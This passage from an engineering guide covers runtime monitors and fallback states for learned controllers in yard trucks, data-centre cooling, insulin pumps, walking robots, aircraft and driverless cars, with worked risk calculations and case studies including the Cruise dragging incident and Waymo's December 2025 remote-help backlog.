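Hess and colleagues argue that such filters reduce risk as a safe state does, by lowering P_C|E in the formula from the first section. A filter can also limit the harm from drift in the data, because it checks where a command leads, whatever input produced it. Hess and colleagues expect that one proof could cover a whole class of similar situations and so reduce testing, but they list this as an open question. Engineers still have to identify the hazards and define the operational design domain.

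### What a monitor can watch

All of these filters need a correct measurement of the gap, and the network that misses the crouching worker can't supply one, so the choice of what to monitor matters.

| What the monitor watches | Example on the truck | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The input | It slows the truck when a camera picture differs from the training images | A picture that looks familiar but that the network misreads |
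| The model's uncertainty | It slows the truck when the network's confidence is low | A confident error |
| The output | It raises an alarm when a detected person vanishes from one picture to the next | A person whom the network never detected, or an error that no rule covers |
| The state of the controlled system | It compares the gap measured by a laser scanner with the stopping distance | Anything the scanner can't detect |

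Input and uncertainty monitors can act before a wrong command has any effect. However, Yang and Wang point out that these monitors depend on the particular model and data set and don't give firm guarantees. Their own monitor watched the output and flagged 29 of 31 failures. Its rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one run, low sun blinded the camera and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor flagged this because the network had detected the pedestrian earlier. The rule would not help the crouching worker if the network never classified him as a person.

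A monitor that watches the state of the system doesn't depend on the network having noticed anything. Winther and Fredriksen add that it gives the learned controller the most freedom, since it can wait until the last possible moment. This works only if the state changes slowly enough for the fallback to act. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a laser-based detector with a provable range for this purpose. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

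y ≥ kx + b

where k and b are constants of the sensor and the algorithm (this b is not the braking rate). Suppose that k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 m for the truck. The detector then finds a crouching worker 0.8 m tall at up to 30 m, but a worker lying down, 0.3 m tall, only within 5 m. The truck can stop in that distance from about 3.5 m/s, but not from 4.6 m/s. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so their guarantee would not cover someone walking towards the truck.

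A monitor also misses faults that its designers didn't build it to check for. Tsai and Hariri (2026) demonstrated this in a highway simulator in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They injected faults that made a route planner skip checkpoints, enter forbidden zones or run short of fuel, and they ran six designs 108 times each. Without a monitor, the car completed its mission in 44% of runs. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, the success rate was still 44%, and the monitor detected none of the mission faults. Tsai and Hariri's monitor, which predicted both the car's motion and its mission progress several steps ahead, raised the success rate to 73%, with a detection rate of 59%.

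The planner in these runs followed written rules, so the faults were artificial. In a smaller test with a learned controller and 36 runs per design, the same monitor raised success from 28% to 75% and detected 89% of the faults. These detection rates aren't directly comparable with Yang and Wang's 93.5%, because the faults and rules differed.

### What false alarms cost

A more sensitive monitor usually catches more failures but also stops the truck more often for no reason. Suppose the operator wants to eliminate the truck's 4 × 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures an hour and adds a second monitor. The new monitor causes one needless stop per 100 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 is hazardous, for example because a forklift is close behind. The added hazard is

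10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ hazardous events an hour

Even if the new monitor catches every remaining failure, it removes 4 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous events an hour and adds 10⁻⁵ through needless stops, so the yard has more hazardous events than before. The needless stops alone reach the SIL 1 limit. To avoid raising the hazardous event rate, the monitor may cause at most one needless stop in 250 hours, or one in 25,000 hours if one stop in ten were hazardous, as in the earlier calculation.

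This comparison treats all hazardous events as equally serious. If a collision with a forklift were a quarter as likely to cause severe injury as running over a worker, the added hazard would count as 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ events an hour, and the monitor would be worthwhile. The operator therefore needs to estimate how severe both kinds of accident are before choosing the monitor's sensitivity.

Few published tests are long enough to show such a low rate of false alarms. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 3.6 million in 100 hours, and at most one of those can be allowed to cause a needless stop. By the earlier calculation, Yang and Wang's 100 runs without a false alarm are still consistent with up to 36 times that rate. Tsai and Hariri's monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. On the truck, a 1% rate would mean a needless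 intervention every ten seconds. The mission success rates in Tsai and Hariri's test are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting, so the differences between settings may be due to chance.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring three alarms in a row before the truck stops. At ten decisions a second, this adds 0.2 seconds to the delay, which lowers the truck's speed limit from 4.6 to 4.3 m/s with a 12 m view. The benefit is also limited because a shadow that looks like a person in one picture will probably still look like one in the next.

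A milder response can also make false alarms less dangerous. Bansal and colleagues' monitor brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and does not respond to obstacles further away. In another part of the design, the monitor first sends the learned planner the limit that its command would break, and overrides the planner only if the revised command is also unsafe.

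### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. It takes control only at the last moment, which helps keep needless interventions rare. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports 34 of these F-16 accidents, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004.

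The system runs in the background and, when a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without any action from the pilot. According to Air Combat Command, it is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014 and that its first save came a split second before impact, during a steep strafing attack. In a later case, it recovered the aircraft of a pilot who had lost consciousness. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

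The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but it helped develop the system. These counts of saves omit crashes that the system failed to prevent and needless pull-ups, so they can't establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

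Auto GCAS is still good evidence that a simple automatic fallback can save lives by taking over from a much more capable controller. However, that controller is a human pilot, and the ground doesn't move. The yard truck's monitor has to detect moving people, which makes it harder to wait until the last moment before switching.

### How the switch fails

**Late switching.** A monitor can detect every failure and still act too late. In Tsai and Hariri's experiment, monitors that predicted only one or two steps ahead activated the fallback about 15 to 17 times per run, yet only 52–54% of runs succeeded. Monitors that predicted four steps ahead activated it about five times per run, and 72% of runs succeeded. Frequent interventions with poor results are therefore a warning sign of late switching. If the truck is moving at 4.6 m/s and someone is walking towards it, each tenth of a second of delay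 shrinks the gap between them by 0.6 m.

To test for late switching, engineers can drive the truck towards a moving dummy at the highest permitted speed, inject a fault at a known moment, and record the spare distance when the brakes engage. The truck fails the test if this distance is negative. It might still miss the dummy by luck, perhaps because the dummy slowed down, and engineers who recorded only collisions would count that run as a success.

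Control can switch rapidly back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback. Suppose the fallback brakes at the edge of the safe set, the monitor returns control as soon as the truck is back inside, and the learned controller immediately accelerates towards the edge again. The truck then jerks and its brakes wear out. Hess and colleagues describe barrier-function filters as a way to avoid this, but Jäger and colleagues argue that small fluctuations near the edge can also turn those filters' limits on and off. Designers should therefore test for rapid switching whichever filter they choose.

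The test holds the truck near the edge, for example behind a slowly moving vehicle, and counts the switches per minute under realistic sensor noise. The usual way to reduce switching is to leave a gap between the threshold at which the fallback takes control and the one at which it returns it. On the robot tested by Jäger and colleagues, the fallback returns control only when the robot is well inside the inner region. On the truck, the fallback might take over when the spare distance reaches zero and keep control until it exceeds 2 m. A larger gap reduces switching but leaves the fallback in control for longer.

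**A shared sensor or cause.** The cracked solder joint from the first section could disable both the learned controller and the filter. If the speed sensor reads 2 m/s while the truck is moving at 4 m/s, the filter calculates that the truck needs 4.25 m to stop for an approaching person, when it actually needs 9.75 m. The filter therefore intervenes 5.5 m too late, and it can't detect the error from its own calculation.

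Bansal and colleagues prove a related rule for the information that a monitor receives. If the monitor uses output from the same program that prepares images for the obstacle-detection network, a single fault can cause errors in both, so the guarantee no longer holds. They allow the monitor to use the learned lane detector because its output doesn't feed into obstacle detection. The guarantee still covers a failure of the obstacle detector alone, but if both detectors fail together, the risk can be higher than with a fully separate monitor. In their test vehicle, one network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs, so the assumption that the two are independent needs its own evidence.

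A monitor that catches most failures can still miss too many if even a modest share of them occur in conditions where it fails too. Suppose a fifth of the network's 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour happen in low sun, which also blinds a camera-based monitor. The monitor misses all of these, or 8 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, and if it catches 90% of the rest, it misses another 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The total of 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ an hour is above the SIL 1 limit. If the monitor caught 90% of failures in all conditions, it would miss 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is below the limit.

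*GURU* (2026) cites operating experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use different designs. For the truck, this favours a laser scanner with conventional software over a second camera network. Engineers can check for remaining overlaps by disturbing each shared part in turn, such as the power supply, clock, speed signal and lens, and confirming that the truck still stops.

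Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs in which their monitor failed to save the mission. The fallback activated in all 30 but could not recover the situation, and in 24 of them the car broke a driving-safety limit. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Unlike Jäger and colleagues, they had not computed in advance which states the fallback could recover from. Tests that only count how often the monitor raises an alarm would miss this problem. Engineers also have to test the fallback by letting it take over from the most difficult states in which the monitor might call on it, such as driving at the top permitted speed on wet tarmac with the heaviest trailer.

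A fallback that worked in those tests can break later without anyone noticing. Suppose the truck's emergency brake develops a hidden fault once in 100,000 operating hours. The average probability that it is already broken when the truck needs it is about half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. This is 3% with one test a year, or every 6,000 operating hours, and less than 0.01% with a test at the start of each working day, or about every 16 hours. The daily test should use the same signal path as a real emergency, because pressing the brake pedal doesn't test whether the monitor can apply the brake.

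## Choosing a fallback for machines that cannot simply be switched off

The yard truck's fallback is simple because a truck that brakes to a standstill usually stays there. A cooling plant, an insulin pump, a walking robot and an aircraft become dangerous anywhere from about a second to several hours after control ends. The table gives rough times, assuming the controller stops and nothing replaces it.

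| Machine | Is the controller learned? | After a second | After a minute | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Yes in Google's 2018 system; most plants follow written rules | No noticeable change | Servers warm up if fans or pumps have stopped | Servers may have overheated and shut down |
| Insulin pump | Mostly no in commercial systems; yes in some research | No noticeable change | No noticeable change | Glucose is drifting while earlier doses still act |
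| Walking robot | Often yes | It is falling | It is on the floor | It is on the floor |
| Aircraft | No in airliners; yes in some experimental aircraft | A stable aircraft flies on, but an unstable fighter may be out of control | It may have left its course or hit the ground | It has very likely crashed |

### Data-centre cooling

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling can't stop for long while they run. In a hypothetical hall with 1 MW of servers and 2,000 m³ of air, warming the air by one degree takes about 2.4 MJ, so the hall would warm by 10 °C in 24 seconds if the air alone absorbed the heat. Walls and racks also absorb heat, which slows the warming. A tank of 100 m³ of chilled water that can warm by 6 °C would absorb the full load for 42 minutes, provided the pumps and fans keep running.

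In 2018 Google announced that neural networks were controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and the networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then picked the actions predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that an earlier version, which only advised the data-centre managers, saved around 40% of cooling energy. The autonomous version saved 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Its designers had restricted it to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings for more safety.

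Gasparik and colleagues report eight safeguards. One discarded any action in which the system had low confidence. Another checked each action twice, first in the cloud against the operators' limits and then at the plant against the local control system's own limits. The operators could also leave AI control at any time, which would return the plant to its on-site rules.

Those rules make a good fallback. They had run such plants for years, so they can hold the temperature for as long as necessary, though they use more energy. They work without the network but share many sensors and chillers with the learned controller. They also need the plant to be in a condition they can take over. If the learned controller has switched off chillers to save energy and a restart takes five minutes, a hall that overheats in four minutes will overheat before the chillers are back. The local limits therefore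 have to keep enough chillers running or enough water cold, just as the truck's speed governor keeps it able to stop.

The last resort after the on-site rules is to switch off the servers. This removes the source of heat and needs no further control. Nobody in the building is at risk, but everyone who relies on the servers loses them, so whether this counts as a safe state depends on who those users are. An operator hosting a hospital's records would probably not consider it safe.

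Google may have changed the safeguards since the 2018 account. Learned cooling control has also spread further. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported trials in two commercial facilities in 2022, with savings of about 9% and 13%, and Meta described its own use of reinforcement learning in data centres in 2024. Gasparik and colleagues report the energy savings but not how often a plant has had to fall back, which is important for a safety assessment.

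For example, suppose the network underestimates the afternoon's load and switches off a chiller. Every setting is within limits, so both checks accept the change. The failure is dangerous because the hall will overheat if nobody intervenes. With the 42-minute tank, it also counts as detected, because the temperature alarm leaves enough time for the five-minute restart. In a hall with no tank and only four minutes to spare, the same alarm comes too late to count as detection.

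### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An automated system measures their glucose with a sensor under the skin, and a controller adjusts the insulin dose from a pump every few minutes. Too much insulin can make the wearer lose consciousness, while too little lets glucose rise and, over some hours, leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Engineers wrote the control rules in most commercial systems, although some adjust their settings to the wearer's recent needs. Rismani and colleagues analysed a controller trained by reinforcement learning instead.

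*Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025) states that all existing closed-loop insulin systems return to the wearer's preset basal rate, a steady background dose, when they fail. Basal insulin makes up about 30–50% of the daily total, so the wearer must dose for meals manually. The paper warns that a badly set basal rate can cause persistently high or low glucose. The error may have gone unnoticed for months because the controller was correcting for it.

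Suppose the preset rate is 0.2 units an hour too high, and each extra unit lowers this person's glucose by 2.8 mmol/l. If their glucose starts at 6.5 mmol/l, it would fall to about 3.7 after five hours in fallback, just below the usual threshold for low glucose of 3.9. After eight hours, a night's sleep, it would be about 2.0. This simplified calculation ignores the body's own defences, but it shows why an alarm that doesn't wake the wearer is a weakness in the fallback.

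The pump can also suspend delivery, which protects against low glucose for a while. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, whose effect fades over roughly three to five hours, so the wearer has no long-acting reserve. After a complete interruption, ketoacidosis can develop within roughly four to ten hours. Manufacturers therefore limit how long these modes can run. Medtronic's early low-glucose suspend function paused delivery for at most two hours, then restarted it. Its MiniMed 670G could run at a cautious fixed rate without usable sensor data for up to 90 minutes, then returned to the wearer's own settings. These limits apply to particular products, and a person who is ill or has just eaten may have less time.

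Both fallbacks are safe only for a limited time. Like braking a truck that is already too close to stop, they can also come too late, because a pump can't withdraw insulin it has already delivered. Suppose a learned controller mistakes a rise in glucose after hard exercise for a meal and delivers 3 units that the wearer doesn't need. If the normal basal rate is 1 unit an hour, suspending delivery for two hours withholds 2 units and leaves an excess of at least 1 unit. This failure is dangerous even if the monitor notices it a minute later, because the wearer now needs sugar, which the pump can't supply.

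A limit on the dose has to prevent this in advance. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers consider capping the total delivered over time, including the part to which the body has not yet responded. The guidance isn't legally binding.

### What the medical rules require of a fallback

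The international standard for such controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, covers devices that adjust a quantity measured from the patient, such as blood glucose or temperature. IEC (2007) listed neural networks among the controllers in scope and cautioned that classical software validation can be insufficient to keep the risk acceptable under all clinical conditions.

FDA takes its definition of a fallback mode from this standard, which defines it as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The unneeded 3 units would not trigger this mode, since every part of the pump is working. But FDA also recommends that devices detect unsafe conditions in general, and tell the user when the device is close to its safe limits or can't control the patient's condition.

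Most of the guidance on fallback concerns the person who takes over. The device must not hinder the user, and its designers should consider how quickly the user can react, whether the user can reach the necessary settings, and what training the user needs. They should then verify that users can take over. In FDA's example, a sensor comes loose from a patient who is receiving a drug. The device notifies the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined rate. It also shows how much drug the patient has had, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem.

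Returning to automatic control needs as much care as switching to the fallback. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. If the user injected 4 units of insulin by hand during the outage and the controller has no record of it, the controller may dose again for the same high glucose.

Under the amendment that IEC (2020) put to a final vote, a monitor that only stops an infusion when a reading crosses a limit is a safety interlock, not a closed-loop controller. If it also restarts the infusion when the reading recovers, it counts as a closed-loop controller. An engineer who adds an automatic restart for convenience has therefore built a second closed-loop controller, with its own development requirements under the standard.

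The amendment also requires manufacturers to describe the modes of operation and log the main variables. FDA suggests logging every mode change as well, and a trial in adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis shows why. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* (2021) reports one episode of severe hypoglycaemia. It occurred during the closed-loop period of the study, but the system had not been running at the time or in the 24 hours before. Without a record of the mode, an analyst would attribute the episode to the controller. One event can't show that patients are less safe when the controller is off, but a developer who logs only the hours of automatic control couldn't tell whether they are.

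Neither document settles how to test a learned controller. FDA says it does not intend the guidance to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training, explain how the patients in the data represent the intended users, and discuss the test plan with the agency.

### Walking robots

An emergency stop on most factory machines removes power. On a two-legged robot in mid-stride, this starts a fall. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at

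√(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. That is faster than the yard truck at top speed. From a standing lean of two degrees, the fall takes about a second and a half, too short for a person nearby to do much about it.

The safe state is a robot that is sitting, kneeling or lying down, which needs no power to stay there. The difficulty is reaching it. A simple model of walking treats the robot as a weight on a massless leg, and shows how far ahead of its centre of mass the robot must plant a foot to come to rest:

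x = v√(l/g)

Here v is the forward speed and l is the height of the centre of mass. Robotics researchers call this spot the capture point. With l at 0.9 m, it lies 0.15 m ahead at 0.5 m/s and 0.30 m ahead at 1 m/s. A robot whose toes reach 0.15 m ahead can stop without taking another step at 0.5 m/s, but at 1 m/s it has to take one before it can begin to sit down.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, calls this kind of response a category 1 stop. The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and only then does the power go off. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A biped's emergency stop should normally be category 1, so its batteries, motors and balance sensors must keep working for a few seconds after someone presses the button. If the fault is in the power supply, motors wired to resist motion can slow the collapse. This works better for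 a four-legged robot, which sinks onto its belly, than for a biped, which may still topple sideways.

Many recent legged robots walk with a controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. If the same network also performs the sit-down, the robot fails the second test of a safe state, because nothing except the learned controller can bring it to rest. A separate conventional balance controller would pass, but a learned controller that runs, jumps or twists may put the robot in states from which the conventional one cannot recover. The monitor then has to limit the learned controller to speeds and postures from which the conventional one can still sit the robot down, which leaves some of the trained agility unused.

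Whether a fallback is safe also depends on the surroundings. A robot that sits down on a staircase may slide, and one that kneels while carrying a crate may drop it on someone's foot. An operator can mark routes where sitting is safe and keep people more than a body length away from the robot while it walks.

No published ISO standard yet covers robots that balance actively in factories, though one has been proposed. In its notice of the proposal, BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes such robots, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including control methods for hardware failures and falls, while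 fewer dealt with standards.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the industrial part of the gap. ISO says it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it does not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

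The standard is still a draft. By June 2026 it had reached committee-draft consultation, in which national bodies comment on the text. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish around May 2028, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, told the outlet that falls after a loss of power are among the new hazards the standard has to address. A parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe has been under way since January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. Suppliers can currently claim conformity only with a draft, so the buyer should ask which draft, and ask to see the test of the sit-down.

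A false alarm that would be safe for the truck in an empty lane can be dangerous with a walking biped. If a monitor wrongly cuts the biped's power while it is walking beside a worker, the loss of power makes it fall.

### Aircraft

An aircraft in flight has no safe state that holds without control, so the fallback has to keep flying it until it lands. That may take hours, because some twin-engined airliners are approved for routes on which the nearest usable airport is more than three hours away when flying on one engine.

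The best-known example of stepping down to simpler control comes from today's airliners, although engineers wrote their flight control rules and none were learned through training. On an Airbus with electronic flight controls, the default mode is normal law, in which the computers interpret the pilot's stick input as a request for a manoeuvre and block requests that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply. When the computers lose information they need, such as a reliable airspeed, they change to alternate law, which drops some of these protections. In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick. Each step down depends on fewer sensors and leaves more to the pilots.

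Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its fallback worked as designed. Ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic at night, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls went to alternate law. The aircraft was still flyable, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But the crew, surprised and without the usual stall protection, held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The reversion met its specification by reaching the intended state, but counting that as a success is useless as a safety measure. FDA's advice to plan for the user's reaction time and training also applies to cockpits.

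The relevant standard for a learned controller is ASTM F3269, ASTM International's practice for run-time assurance. The 2017 first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision widened it to aircraft systems in general. The standard applies the Simplex arrangement to aircraft, with a verified recovery function as the fallback. Engineers also have to assure the switch and the monitor's inputs.

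The standard describes an architecture but can't guarantee that a given aircraft has a suitable recovery. The F-16's ground collision system needs only a few seconds of recovery, because a pilot then resumes control. If a learned controller caused the dive, returning control to it would risk another. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned controllers have flown in mock dogfights, carries safety pilots who can take over. An aircraft without a pilot needs a recovery function that can bring it to the ground on its own.

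On a small drone, the fallback might be to fly back to base, land at the nearest clear spot or release a parachute, and the right choice depends on the energy left. Suppose a drone is 3 km from base, flies at 10 m/s and needs 60 seconds to land. In calm air it needs 360 seconds of battery to return and land. Against a headwind of 4 m/s, the return alone takes 500 seconds, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while at least 560 seconds remain. If the monitor were set for calm air and switched at 360 seconds, the drone would run out of battery 840 m from base. The set of states from which the drone can recover therefore depends on its battery charge and the wind, and a monitor that checks only for obstacles will not detect when the drone is about to leave that set.

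Finally, suppose the drone's learned controller freezes and keeps repeating its last command, and the monitor takes two seconds to detect the fault. In level flight over open fields with a nearly full battery, the drone travels 20 m further than planned and the recovery function brings it home, so the failure is safe. The same failure is dangerous if the drone is 3 m above a loading area and descending at 2 m/s, because it hits the ground before the recovery function can act.

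## Deciding where and when a driverless car should stop

A car stops within seconds of braking and, unlike an aircraft, needs no further control to stay in place. Its safety then depends on where it stops and how long it stays there. A yard operator can keep trucks out of the fire lane and tell forklift drivers to keep their distance, but the operator of a driverless taxi on a public road can't control how closely other drivers follow it.

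Engineers have long called the stopped condition a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a recommended practice of the engineering association SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. J3016 defines it as a condition to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats this definition. The name is misleading because the condition is merely a stable stop, and its risk need not be minimal, as Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The UN rules on automated driving use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition".

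### From trigger to standstill

According to Standardland's glossary entry *fallback*, a fallback responds either to a failure that affects driving or to a breach of the limits of the operational design domain. Under J3016, a person must take over at level 3 when the system prompts them to, while at level 4 the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

A car usually gets more warning when it is leaving its design domain than when a component fails. A car that is not permitted to drive in fog can measure the visibility falling over several minutes and take the next exit, while a car whose steering motor fails may have a second or two to respond. In either case, the car identifies which sensors and actuators it can still rely on, chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out, and then applies the parking brake and calls for help.

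ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies these manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow its lane, so on a bend it goes into the next lane or off the road. In an in-lane stop, the car keeps following its lane until it stops. More complex manoeuvres move the car out of traffic.

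| Where the car stops | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | It needs the least sensing and steering, and the car stops soonest | Other vehicles may hit the car, and it blocks traffic, including ambulances |
| On the shoulder | The car is out of the traffic | The car has to detect vehicles beside and behind it, and many city streets have no shoulder |
| Off the road, for example in a parking space | Passengers can get out safely, and the car can wait for hours | A system that may be failing has to keep driving for longest |

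The first row depends heavily on the speed of the surrounding traffic. Suppose a driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs about 23 m to stop on a city street at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 120 m on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If a bend on the motorway hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 m away, the driver hits it at about 22 m/s (79 km/h).

The best choice also depends on what has failed and how soon help will come. Suppose a car with damaged side sensors has a collision in one of every 200 attempts to cross to the shoulder, and a car standing in its lane has one every 2,000 minutes on average. If the shoulder itself is safe, crossing is as risky as standing in the lane for ten minutes, so the car should cross if help is half an hour away. With healthy sensors, it might have a collision in only one of every 20,000 crossings. That is the same risk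 as standing in the lane for six seconds, so the car should cross unless it can clear the lane within that time.

BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives an example from each end of this range. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might stop immediately.

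### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian who had stopped in its lane on a crosswalk. The impact knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman used the reports of an external investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds after the taxi's impact | Event |
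|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over and drags her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Staff at the remote assistance centre connect to the taxi's video and sound |
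| 5.8 | The taxi detects abnormal wheel slip and starts slowing down |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

The collision triggered the fallback because the software was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It did so at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

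The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so this was a functional insufficiency. The software had lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her. The taxi's body hid much of her from its laser scanners, which contributed to the software mistaking the collision for a side impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but after the collision the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as a person's. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

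The failure was dangerous, and it doesn't count as detected in the sense used for the yard truck. The wheel-slip monitor limited the harm, but it reacted four seconds after the dragging began and did not identify the cause.

The redacted report gives only one reason why Cruise's engineers had the car pull over at once, which was to reach a minimal risk condition. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that they may also have been responding to public criticism of earlier taxis that blocked lanes.

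The taxi was already standing still when it made the harmful decision. It had asked the remote centre for guidance but didn't wait for an answer, and 0.05 seconds is too short for a person to look at a picture. Staff had a connection within five seconds of the impact, so they would have had a chance to prevent the dragging if the taxi had stayed still until someone confirmed that the way was clear. Waiting would have blocked a lane on a street with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit. Koopman considers it unwise, with current technology, to let a car move by itself after a collision that may have injured someone.

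The fallback therefore had to do more than stop the taxi. One of the five tests for a safe state is whether the system can leave it safely, and the taxi failed that test when it left one stopping place for another that its software rated higher.

### Waymo's queue for remote help

The trigger was different for Waymo's cars in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off many traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, quotes the company's 23 December account in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. According to that account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and delayed answers contributed to congestion on streets that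 were already overloaded. Smith describes cars that appeared to stop in junctions and active travel lanes.

Smith wrote most of his analysis before he added Waymo's statement, and he labels his explanations as speculation. He suggests that the power cut might have disabled wireless communication, that the cars might have rejected everything the remote workers recommended, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly, so that delays grew faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo's account supports a shortage of capacity and weighs against a complete loss of communication, since requests must arrive to form a backlog. But the account comes from the company itself, and it doesn't show how well Waymo managed the queue.

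Such a queue can immobilise most of a fleet. Suppose an operator has 400 cars and five remote workers, who can each answer 60 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car asks once every four hours, so the team receives 100 requests an hour and can answer 300. During a power cut, each moving car asks three times an hour and waits where it is for the answer. With all 400 cars moving, the team would receive 1,200 requests an hour, so the queue grows until only 100 cars are still moving and sending 300 requests an hour. The other 300 cars are stopped in the street, each waiting about an hour for an answer.

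With ten workers, 200 cars would still be waiting, for about 20 minutes each. The operator would need 20 workers to keep up with every car. Or it could change the software so that each car asks at most once every 80 minutes, which would reduce demand to the 300 requests an hour that five workers can answer. The cars would then cross more dark signals without confirmation, and the operator would have to show that they can do so safely.

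A count of successful crossings gives little information about this risk. If one crossing in a hundred had ended with a stalled car, about 70 cars would have been stuck in or near junctions, and one car can block many others. In the pictures, Smith noticed some Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car independently.

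When a single car asks for confirmation and waits, that cautious response would usually count as a safe failure. The same response became hazardous across the fleet because a power cut made many cars ask at once. This was a common-cause event even without a defect in any car. An analyst who classified the stop from one car's log would probably have misclassified it.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

In March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The cause was almost certainly something the cars shared, such as a server, a mobile network, a software update or a map. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 broke down independently once in 1,000 hours, the operator would expect about one breakdown an hour, and the chance of 100 in the same hour would be negligible.

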